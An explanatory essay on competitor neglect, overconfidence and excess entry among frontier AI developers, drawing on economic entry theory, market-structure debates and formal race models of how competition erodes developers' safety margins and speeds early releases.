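# Competitor neglect and excess entry among frontier AI developers

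## What competitor neglect means and how it could be recognised in AI

Competitor neglect is the tendency to decide whether to enter a contest, and how fast to move in it, by looking at one's own strengths while giving too little weight to rivals. Researchers in business strategy and the psychology of judgment have used the idea since the late 1980s to explain why companies crowd into the same markets, build more capacity than their customers need and overpay for acquisitions. The companies that build the most capable AI systems may also misjudge where they stand against one another, and as a result too many may have entered the field and released their models too fast. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, a column for executives, lists AI software among the markets where competitor neglect is particularly common, though it offers no figures for AI.

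A frontier AI developer is a company training general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic lead, and Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) calls the frontier a "two-horse race". Other sources include more companies. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described Meta and SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI, as closing the gap in August, while Google had lost senior researchers and some of its standing. In October Meta released two models called Wonder and claimed that they match the leaders, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Behind these five companies are the Chinese developers, several of which publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Epoch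 AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. Its *Leading AI companies* counts six leading AI firms in China, which together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of frontier developers therefore ranges from two to eleven, depending on how close to the top a company must be. A developer that prepares for only one serious rival has undercounted its competitors if the wider definition is right, but not if Parekh's is.

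### The errors that the term covers

"Competitor neglect" is a loose name for at least three mistakes, and a company can make any one of them without the others.

A blind spot means underestimating how many rivals will enter or how much they will invest. The strategy scholar Michael Porter wrote about the biases, or "blind spots", of competitors. *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis* (Zajac and Bazerman, 1991) later applied the term to the mistakes decision makers make when their own best choice depends on what competitors decide. McKinsey Quarterly describes a medical-equipment maker that was first to market with CT scanners in the 1970s, did not foresee how many others would follow, and eventually left the business. In a hypothetical AI example, a developer commits to a data centre assuming that three rivals will be training models on that scale in 2028, but seven are.

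Overplacement means overestimating how well one compares with others. Suppose a developer knows exactly which six companies it faces and how much each will spend, but ranks its own research team first when an informed outsider would rank it fourth. The developer has overplaced itself without overlooking any competitor.

Reference group neglect is one cause of overplacement. It means failing to consider that competitors also chose to compete because they think they are good. For example, the founders of a new AI company might all belong to the top one per cent of machine-learning researchers and conclude that their chances are excellent. But if their competitors hired from the same one per cent, the founders' advantage over the rest of the profession is almost no evidence that they will beat those competitors. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo named this error in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*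 (1999), which reported the first experiment to separate misjudging one's own skill from misjudging the number of rivals.

Overestimation, by contrast, means believing one's own absolute performance is better than it is, regardless of how rivals perform. A developer has overestimated if it expects its next model to complete 80 per cent of a set of week-long programming tasks and the model completes 55 per cent, even if the developer is still ahead of all its rivals.

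People often treat overestimation and overplacement as one trait, "overconfidence". Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, explain why one can occur with the opposite of the other. In their model, a person's quiz score depends on how easy the quiz was for everybody and on her own skill or luck. After the quiz she has a noisy impression of her own score and no direct information about anybody else's. Suppose everyone expected to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz was easy and everyone scored 8. If ease, individual skill and noise all vary equally, then by Bayes's rule she should raise her estimate of her own score by two-thirds of the three-point surprise, to 7, and her estimate of the others' scores by one-third, to 6. She has underestimated her own score and overplaced herself without any mistake in reasoning. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 2, the same rule gives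 3 for herself and 4 for the others, so she overestimates her score but believes she did worse than the rest.

In this model, a "hard" task is one that proves harder than people expected. The difficulty of frontier AI therefore does not by itself imply that developers will overrate their progress and rate their rivals higher still. A run of better-than-expected results would push them toward overplacement. The model also assumes that people know less about others than about themselves. AI developers can test a competitor's system on the day it comes out, so their ignorance is mostly about unreleased work. That is still a significant gap, since Axios reported that the leading developers hold systems they consider too sensitive for the public.

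The opposite of competitor neglect is believing that rivals are stronger or closer than they are. For example, a developer might hear a rumour that a competitor is three weeks from finishing an equally capable model, cut its remaining tests to release first, and later learn that the competitor had been four months away.

That last illustration shows that entry and haste can have different causes. A company that ignores its rivals will enter a crowded field too readily, but it has no obvious reason to hurry once inside, because haste is a response to competitors. Overestimating rivals would give a company a strong reason to hurry, but that belief should have kept it from entering. A rushed release is therefore poor evidence of competitor neglect unless other evidence shows what the developer believed about its rivals.

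### The inside view and the outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo gave a general explanation of why capable people leave rivals out of account in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that people take an inside view, treating their problem as unique and forecasting from the details of their own plan. People who take the outside view set the plan aside and look at how similar past cases turned out. Kahneman's example was a team writing a school curriculum, whose members guessed that they needed between 18 and 30 months. One of them, asked about comparable teams, recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

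McKinsey Quarterly treats competitor neglect as one form of the inside view, in which a company sees its own plan in vivid detail but not its rivals' plans, and so overlooks its rivals. A weakness of the outside view is that someone must choose the comparison. Kahneman later wrote, in a book extract published in McKinsey Quarterly, that the outside view indicates the right ballpark "if the reference class is properly chosen". For a frontier AI developer, the class could be software start-ups, capital-intensive industries such as railways and telecommunications, or earlier AI laboratories. These have different failure rates, and a developer that rejects all of them as unlike AI may be reasoning from the inside view or may be right.

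### Too many entrants, and too little margin

"Too many" also has two meanings. Excess entry in the private sense means there are so many entrants that the average one should expect to lose money. Excess entry in the social sense means there are more entrants than would be best for society, even if each expects to profit.

Entry can be excessive in the social sense even if nobody misjudges anything. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, trace this to business stealing, the part of an entrant's gain that is taken from rivals and is not new value. Suppose a developer would pay $10 billion to enter and earn $20 billion, of which $17 billion is profit that existing developers would lose. The company would gain $10 billion, but society would lose $7 billion before counting the effect on customers. Including customers may turn that loss into a gain, since a new entrant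 can offer something the others do not (a cheaper model, or one that runs on a laptop) and rarely captures the whole value of that variety in its price. This accounting covers only buyers and sellers, so any increase in the risk of a serious accident from an additional frontier developer would have to be added separately.

A high failure rate does not establish either kind of excess, although a paper on entrepreneurs by Daniela Grieco and Robin Hogarth uses "excess entry" to mean such a rate. If one winner takes a large enough prize, nine in ten entrants can fail even though entrants make money on average.

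Safety margin means the testing, safeguards and delay a developer keeps beyond what would just let it release. Parts of it are measurable from outside:

- the number of days between a finished model and its release, and how many of those days outside testers had with it;
- the safeguards in place at launch, such as filters that block help with weapons or controls against theft of the weights;
- whether the developer published a safety report, and whether it did so on release day or weeks afterwards.

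Each of these can mislead. Ten days of automated testing may cover more than a month of manual testing did, and a constant number of days provides less of a safety margin if the models are becoming more dangerous. The testing required for release can also change. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) noted in August that developers had no formal agreement to slow down but that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. If vetting became mandatory, weeks of testing that a developer had chosen to do would become the minimum for release. That testing would still protect the public, but it would no longer show how much caution the developer would exercise voluntarily.

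### Three explanations of a crowded field

Suppose ten developers with equal chances each spend $50 billion on a contest that one of them will win outright. These invented figures make the rival explanations easy to tell apart.

If ten developers have equal chances of winning a single prize worth $600 billion, each one's stake has an expected value of $60 billion. Entering is then a sound bet if it costs less than that, even though nine of the ten will lose. Economists conventionally explain business failure as the result of rational gambles like this one. Lovallo and Kahneman disputed that explanation in *Delusions of Success* (2003), blaming biased forecasts and pressures inside organisations instead.

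If the prize is worth only $300 billion, the average entrant loses $20 billion, so its decision to enter needs an explanation. It may have underestimated the number of rivals. A developer that expects five contestants, including itself, values its stake at $60 billion and enters. Or it may have overestimated its relative skill. A developer that correctly expects ten contestants, but gives itself a one-in-four chance of winning, values its stake at $75 billion and also enters.

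| Explanation | Contestants it expects | Chance it gives itself | What it expects for the average entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational gamble ($600 billion prize) | 10 | 1 in 10 | a gain of $10 billion |
| Miscounted rivals ($300 billion prize) | 5 | 1 in 5 | a gain of $10 billion |
| Misjudged relative skill ($300 billion prize) | 10 | 1 in 4 | a loss of $20 billion |

The most distinctive prediction, in the last column, is that only a developer that misjudges its skill will say that the field as a whole will lose money and enter anyway. A second check is to add up the chances that all ten give themselves. These sum to one for rational gamblers and, in the example, to two for miscounters and two and a half for overplacers. A total well above one therefore indicates an error about rivals, but not which error. An accurate list of contestants should deter a miscounter but not an overplacer,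 which already had the list.

Developers could also enter at a loss without neglecting their competitors. All ten might count their rivals and rank themselves correctly but believe the prize is $600 billion when it is $300 billion. They would collectively lose money through an error that has nothing to do with rivals, and a survey of their beliefs about one another would not detect it. Grieco and Hogarth raise another possibility, that people like to bet on uncertain outcomes in areas where they feel competent. An entrant with this preference could hold accurate beliefs and still enter at a loss because it likes the bet.

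All of these tests depend on knowing what developers believe, and their announcements are an unreliable guide to that. A published reply to Lovallo and Kahneman, *Delusions of Success: Comment on Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman*, argues that they underrate "the deliberate 'cooking' of forecasts to get ventures started". Frontier developers raise money from investors and recruit from one another, so they have good reason to sound confident whatever they think. Meta may be an example. In August 2026 an employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leaders. In October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a model that, in words quoted by The Straits Times, "brings us to the frontier". A new model came out between the two remarks, so both may have been sincere. Private documents, and forecasts whose makers lose something if they are wrong, are better evidence of belief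 than launch-day statements, but they are much harder to obtain.

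## Economic theory: when free entry brings in too many firms

Mankiw and Whinston proved that business stealing brings too many firms into a broad class of markets even when no firm makes a mistake, contrary to a common presumption among economists that free entry is efficient. Having too many frontier AI developers would therefore not be evidence that any of them neglected its competitors.

### Business stealing and variety

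In the model, a large number of identical firms each decide whether to pay a fixed set-up cost, and those that pay it then compete. Firms keep entering as long as the next one would cover its cost. Mankiw and Whinston compare the resulting number with the number a planner would choose who could control entry but not what firms do afterwards. If all firms sell the same product, too many enter whenever price exceeds the cost of making one more unit and each existing firm sells less when another arrives. With N firms in the market, one more changes society's total gain by

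profit of the entrant + N × (price − marginal cost) × change in each firm's output.

The last factor is negative, because existing firms cut back. The entrant looks only at its own profit and ignores the rest.

Invented figures for the simplest version of the model, with straight-line demand, show how this works. Suppose setting up costs $10 billion and three firms are already in the market, each earning $40 billion before that cost. A fourth would earn $25.6 billion, or $15.6 billion after paying to set up. Customers would gain $24.8 billion from lower prices. But the three existing firms would lose $14.4 billion each, so society would be $2.8 billion worse off. The fourth firm enters anyway, and so do a fifth, sixth and seventh, at which point each firm earns exactly the $10 billion it spent to set up.

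Mankiw and Whinston find that seven firms enter this market when three would be best. With lower set-up costs, 13 firms enter when five would be best, or 26 when eight would be. The waste is smaller than these counts suggest, at 7.8 per cent of the market's potential value with seven firms and 3.8 per cent with 26, because each surplus firm costs little to set up when there are many of them. The waste is much larger if the firms collude on price. Customers then gain nothing from extra entrants, and firms keep entering until set-up costs have used up the whole monopoly profit.

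Product variety has the opposite effect, since a firm that cannot charge for the full value of the variety it adds may stay out even when its entry would benefit society. Mankiw and Whinston found that either effect can be larger, depending on the form of demand. Very fierce price competition can also leave a market with too few firms. If two sellers of the same product would drive the price down to running cost, the second could never recover its set-up cost, so it stays out and the first remains a monopolist.

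Other firms also benefit from knowledge that leaks from an entrant, which receives no payment for it. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) notes that studies find research spending returns more to society than to the company that pays for it. Free entry can therefore bring in too few research firms as well as too many.

### Duplicated effort in research races

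Research adds a form of waste that does not depend on prices. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each pay for research that will succeed at a random date, and more spending makes an early date more likely. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm spends more than would be best for a field of that size, because it ignores how its own spending lowers the other firms' chances. Too many firms also enter. The extra firms do bring the first success sooner on average, even though each firm spends less in a larger field.

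The gain from an additional firm can be small, however. Suppose one firm working alone would take ten years on average to make a discovery. Nine firms working independently at that rate would take about 13 months on average to produce the first success, and ten would take 12. The tenth firm brings the discovery forward by about six weeks but has a one-in-ten chance of taking the entire prize.

Loury's result depends on the losers getting nothing. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, modelled a race between two firms with and without that assumption. When the winner took everything, each firm put in about twice the effort that would have maximised their combined value. When the loser could copy the discovery immediately and for free, each put in just over half the best amount, because each preferred to wait for the other. Cheap copying therefore makes firms more inclined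 to follow than to pay for the discovery themselves.

### Fifteen entrants for a prize that pays for ten

Suppose a contest has a prize of 100, each entrant pays 10 to enter, and all have the same chance of winning. With n entrants, each can expect to win 100/n on average, so entry stops at ten, when expected winnings equal the entry cost. No entrant has made a mistake, but together the ten have spent 100 to win 100. If a single entrant would have produced the same result, 90 of that spending was duplication.

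If every firm overrates its chance of winning by half, each firm in a field of fifteen believes its chance is one in ten when it is really one in fifteen. Entry then seems worth the 10 it costs, so fifteen firms enter, pay 150 in total for a prize of 100, and together lose 50. The same loss results if every firm judges its ability correctly but notices only two of every three contestants, because a field of fifteen then looks like a field of ten.

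An observer who sees fifteen entrants and a loss of 50 cannot tell whether the firms misjudged their ability or overlooked some of their rivals. If the prize was uncertain, they may have made no error. For example, if everyone knew that the prize would be either 100 or 200, with equal odds, its average value of 150 would justify fifteen entrants. Together they would lose 50 if the prize was 100 and gain 50 if it was 200. It would take a long run of similar contests to distinguish bad luck from error, and frontier AI is a single contest that is still going on.

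A field of ten firms could also result from poor judgment. If firms overestimate their chances of winning by half and underestimate the prize by a third, the two errors cancel and ten firms enter, just as they would if they had judged both correctly. The number of frontier developers is therefore very weak evidence for or against competitor neglect.

### How far AI meets the conditions

Training a frontier model is expensive, so AI has the large set-up costs that the theory requires. Gilbert describes a result by the economist John Sutton that if entrants must at least break even, a market with very high sunk costs has to be concentrated enough for profits to cover them. In the example above, raising the cost of entry from 10 to 25 cuts the number of firms the market can support from ten to four. Rising training costs should therefore have reduced the number of frontier developers, unless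 their estimates of the prize rose as fast.

It is less clear that developers charge much more than their running costs. Korinek and Vipra wrote in *Concentrating Intelligence* (November 2024) that many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Prices have since fallen a long way. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold in total, and find that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than comparable closed ones. Running costs have fallen too, so low prices do not necessarily mean thin margins.

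If models were identical and sold at the cost of running them, no second developer could recover its training costs. Yet by the time Korinek and Vipra wrote, 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4, which no other model had matched a year earlier. These developers may have expected their products to differ enough to be profitable, or they may have misjudged the competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the developers expected much larger rewards later. Meta had a further reason to enter, since it earned its money from advertising and lost little by giving its Llama models away.

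The best evidence on business stealing comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use there around three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its previous model fell, but use of competing models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook comparable models without an obvious drop in their use. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users without a visible loss elsewhere, though at first it was free and rationed. Popular applications used several companies' models side by side. Fradkin concluded that the models are not close copies of one another and that some releases enlarge the market.

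These findings probably understate business stealing. Traffic on OpenRouter grew about fivefold during the three months, so a competitor's use could hold steady even if an entrant took customers the competitor would otherwise have gained. Mankiw and Whinston's model counts this as a loss because it compares rivals' sales with what they would have sold without the entrant. OpenRouter's data also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. In an earlier working paper from the same project, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that most firms concentrated their use on a single model. They also made a preliminary estimate that a 10 per cent price cut raised use by only slightly more than 10 per cent in the short run. If that holds for the whole market, lower prices bring in hardly any new spending, and a developer that competes on price alone gains revenue mostly at its rivals' expense.

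No one has yet measured whether business stealing outweighs variety in AI, and the usual method would not transfer easily. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, one of the first attempts to quantify inefficient entry, used data from 135 American metropolitan markets with different numbers of stations. Frontier AI is close to a single world market, so there are few separate markets to compare. The paper also estimated stations' costs by assuming that stations enter as long as entry is profitable. Making the same assumption about AI developers would rule out in advance the possibility being studied, that some entered when it was unprofitable.

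### Does AI tend towards monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure. Goldstein and Salib (2026) set out their case in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* before disputing it. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains users, while a second developer has to pay for its own training. A popular product also collects more data from its users, which can improve the model and attract more of them. Korinek and Vipra saw a similar risk of future concentration, but noted that xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

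Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market they open up, and that followers can stay close behind the leader for a fraction of its spending. Better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given ability about every eight months. Each further step in ability also takes a disproportionate increase in computing power, so a model slightly worse than the best is far cheaper to train. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a much stronger model for just over $5 million.

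User data will probably matter less for AI developers than it did for social media companies, because developers now improve their models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers. Customers may also keep paying for several models that have different strengths.

The argument about followers fits the record well, including the four-month average lag that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models. The argument about training costs is weaker because it includes only the cost of one training run. A frontier developer also pays for the experiments behind that run and must soon pay for a successor. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies were losing money, and attribute this mainly to investment in research and growth. But much of that research is a cost of staying at the frontier. DeepSeek's $5 million figure also excludes earlier research, though a company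 that copies the method can now skip most of it.

Fast following could also become harder. If a developer's best model did most of the work of building the next one, a small lead might grow, and followers would have less to learn from if the developer didn't release that model. Goldstein and Salib also leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so they cannot rule out that an advantage in those markets would lead to one in AI models.

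The two positions imply different kinds of excess entry. If AI is a natural monopoly, the prize could be large enough to make entry a rational gamble for every developer, even though most of the losers' spending would be duplication. If Goldstein and Salib are right, competition will pass most of the gains to customers. They describe a possible future in which four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 but keep only 1 per cent as profit. Investors do badly in this scenario and society does very well, so there could be too many entrants from investors' point of view but not from society's.

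Goldstein and Salib also defend duplication itself, arguing that because experts disagree about which research directions will work, the only way to find out is to let many companies try, even though most attempts will fail. How well this answers Loury depends on how much the companies' approaches differ. In Loury's model, firms succeed or fail independently. If ten developers followed the same approach, they would tend to fail together, and the tenth would add even less than six weeks. A tenth developer with a different approach might find something the other nine would have missed.

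### A risk that no entrant pays for

Goldstein and Salib treat market power as a separate problem from the dangers of AI, such as help with biological weapons or systems that escape human control. That is reasonable in an essay about monopoly, but anyone judging how many developers there should be has to consider both.

In the earlier example, a fourth firm gained $15.6 billion by entering and left society $2.8 billion worse off. Suppose that firm is an AI developer, and the variety its model adds is worth $10 billion to customers beyond what they pay. Society now gains $7.2 billion from its entry. But if the developer also adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $1 trillion, the expected damage is $10 billion and society is again $2.8 billion worse off. The developer gains $15.6 billion in each case, because customers receive the benefit of variety and outsiders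 bear the risk. Courts could make the developer pay for some of the harm, but only up to the value of what it owns.

How much risk another developer adds depends on the type of danger. Misuse by customers grows with total use, so a developer that merely takes customers from its rivals may add little risk. Theft of a model's weights or an accident during training can happen separately at each company, so those risks grow with the number of developers even if total use stays the same. Open weights cut prices for users, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it. A new developer could also reduce the danger by inventing a safeguard that its competitors adopt, though it would receive little payment for that benefit. This reasoning holds each developer's safety margin fixed, but a new rival may lead developers to change it.

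## Race models: how rivals and beliefs about them change safety

Race models describe developers that can gain speed by giving up safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show that an extra competitor usually makes an AI disaster more likely, even if every team judges its rivals correctly. Later researchers added luck, early releases and the chance to slow down together, and found that some of the original conclusions no longer held.

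### A race decided by capability and caution

Each of n teams starts with a random capability c between 0 and µ, then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.4 scores 0.3. It beats a more capable and more careful team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8, which scores 0.1. The winning team's AI then has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

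A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, e can stand for how much a developer loses by coming second, which is little if several developers can sell their models profitably. Cutting corners helps a team less when the range µ is larger. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score, which often decides the race when µ is 1 but rarely when µ is 10.

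Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, the probability that its strongest rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the gain is se × ε/µ.
- The risk of disaster rises by ε in the races it would have won anyway. These are 1/n of all races, so the cost is ε/n.

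Teams keep cutting safety until further cuts no longer benefit them, which happens at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en, and zero otherwise. With e = µ = 1, it is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. A larger field is more dangerous because a team's own carelessness harms it only in the races it would have won anyway, and each team has fewer of those when it has more rivals.

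### What teams know about one another

Teams that know their own capability but nobody else's choose a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams therefore choose more safety, and less capable ones take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory race, where players who fell behind took more risks.

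If every team's capability is public, only the top two teams, separated by a capability gap Δ, matter. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then expects a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. A close race is dangerous because the leader must give up most of its safety to stay ahead.

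The formulas give these risks of disaster for two sets of values:

| What teams know | e = 1, µ = 1: two teams | e = 1, µ = 1: five teams | e = 0.5, µ = 4: two teams | e = 0.5, µ = 4: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams raise the risk or leave it at zero, except in one case. Five teams are slightly safer than two when teams know only their own capability, e is 0.5 and µ is 4. Each team is less careful when there are five, and needs a capability of 3 to choose full safety, compared with 1.5 when there are two. But the best of five teams is usually strong. Although the winner falls short of full safety in 24 per cent of five-team races, compared with 14 per cent of two-team races, the average risk in those races is one in six with five teams and one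 in three with two. If µ is 3 instead of 4, the exception disappears, and the risk is 17 per cent with five teams and 8 per cent with two.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, and called this a curse of too much information. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. For two teams with e = µ = 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if all capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. Complete ignorance was a fair description of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's developers can test one another's released models, so their situation is somewhere between private and public knowledge.

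### Mistaken beliefs

These results all assume that teams hold correct beliefs. The calculations below use the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with mistaken beliefs, and do not appear in the paper itself.

With public information and e = 1, a leader that knows it is ahead by 0.3 chooses safety of 0.3, and the risk is 70 per cent. If it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.1, it cuts safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent, even though it would have won with safety of 0.3.

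The effect of overrating a lead on risk depends on the size of the error. A leader that thinks it is ahead by 0.5 chooses safety of 0.5. If the second team knows both the true gap and the leader's mistake, it can win with safety just under 0.2, and the risk of disaster is about 80 per cent. If the leader thinks it is ahead by 0.9, the second team can win with safety just under 0.6, and the risk is about 40 per cent, far lower than if the leader had been right. A slight overestimate is the most dangerous. A leader that thinks its lead is 0.31 loses to a second team with safety just under 0.01, and a disaster is almost certain. The overconfident leader loses the race in each of these cases.

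The pattern is similar but milder at e = 0.5. The risk is 40 per cent if the leader is right, almost 70 per cent if it slightly overrates its lead, and 30 per cent if it thinks the lead is 0.5 or more. The risk also depends heavily on what the second team knows. At e = 1, a second team that expected the leader to be well informed would choose no safety, because this would keep such a leader's safety level at 0.3. If the leader were in fact overconfident, the second team would win by accident and be certain to cause a disaster.

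Miscounting rivals has a simpler effect. Suppose five teams are racing with no information about capability and e = µ = 1, but each thinks there are only two. They all choose safety of 0.5, so the risk is 50 per cent instead of 80. If five developers enter a field because each expects only one rival, the race is therefore no more dangerous than a race between two until they learn about one another. Two teams that wrongly believe they are among five choose safety of only 0.2 and face a risk of 80 per cent.

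### Decisiveness and disclosure

Armstrong and colleagues let the highest score win every time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e<sup>mk₁</sup> / (e<sup>mk₁</sup> + e<sup>mk₂</sup>),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the original model.

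More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. The authors think decisiveness is low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the goal becomes clearer. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible, and American spending rose sharply.

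Disclosing capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, since the one behind has little hope of catching up, but rivals that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. For enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. In a close race, more luck makes cutting corners much less rewarding, so both sides quickly become more careful. If capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that know they are weak, and their caution increases more slowly as luck matters more.

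The authors illustrate these effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would soon have hundreds. The United States raced to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles while the Soviet Union had four. When the Soviet Union openly launched its Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States could see that it was only slightly behind and launched its own within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. The cases fit the model, but the authors chose them as illustrations and did not measure how much safety anyone gave up. The missile example is mainly evidence that overestimating a rival can speed up a race.

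It is unclear how decisive a lead in the race between frontier AI developers is. Followers have stayed within months of the leaders, and several developers sell their models to the same customers, which suggests that a small lead decides little. That could change if AI systems start building their own successors. A developer that believes the next few months will decide everything has the same reason to cut safety whether or not it is right.

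Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Risk then rises, partly because each side controls less of the total danger and so gains less from its own caution. This version is closer to AI development than a race with a single winner, since several developers train and release powerful models.

### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied when a developer releases a model before testing it. Two firms each have a model that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its model in the first of two periods, or test it first and decide in the second whether to release it. They call a first-period release "entry", which here means early deployment, not the founding of a company. A firm that releases an unsafe model must pay for part of the damage and can then withdraw the model.

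An example with invented figures shows how competition leads to premature release. Suppose a safe model earns its developer 1 in each period, an unsafe one costs it 1, and 55 per cent of models are unsafe. Tests would catch every unsafe model. If only one firm releases an untested model, it loses 0.1 on average in the first period. If both do, they share the market and lose 0.05 each. But a firm that releases a safe model first keeps 80 per cent of the market when its rival arrives, instead of half. This lead is worth 0.3 if both models are safe.

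If the two models have unrelated flaws, both are safe about 20 per cent of the time, so the head start is worth 0.06 on average. That is less than the 0.1 a firm loses by releasing early alone, but more than the 0.05 it loses by releasing early when its rival does too. So both firms may wait, or both may rush because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the models have the same flaws, both are safe 45 per cent of the time and the head start is worth 0.135. Each firm then releases early regardless of what it expects its rival to do, and each ends up 0.05 worse off than if both had waited. Developers that build their models in similar ways are therefore more likely to rush.

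The opposite can happen if tests are unreliable, with each firm waiting for the other to release first. When two models have the same flaws, a firm can learn whether its own model is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Suppose 62 per cent of models are unsafe, tests catch three-quarters of them, and an early firm keeps 60 per cent of the market. A firm that releases first on its own expects to lose 0.01 over the two periods, while a rival that watches expects to gain 0.15. Neither therefore goes first, and each expects to gain 0.05, less than the 0.07 each would expect if both released early.

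Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but it is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' combined profit. If an unsafe model would do great harm to outsiders, society is usually better off when neither firm releases early. Choi and colleagues' model also understates the danger of open-weight releases, which developers cannot withdraw.

### When developers can slow down together

Unlike the models so far, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets developers see a rival slow down and then decide to do the same. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good, and each sees immediately if the other stops. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

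The race then goes no further than the point at which a firm would choose to stop if its rival stayed at the same level. Before that point, a firm whose rival stayed put would gain more from advancing than it would lose from the added danger. At that point, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. This limit is also where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. Neither firm in the model believes this, but an observer could mistake their rational behaviour for competitor neglect.

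Two firms can race well past the point where a single firm would stop. Under the formulas, with one set of illustrative values, a firm whose rival has made no progress would stop at about 1.9 units of progress, while two firms may continue to about 3.5, where the danger is nearly twice as high.

Stopping in time depends on fast information and on trust. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each suspects that the other would never stop. When that suspicion is strong enough, two rational firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, faster information can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

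Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Firms that "race" go at full speed, and firms that "pace" stay level with safety research.

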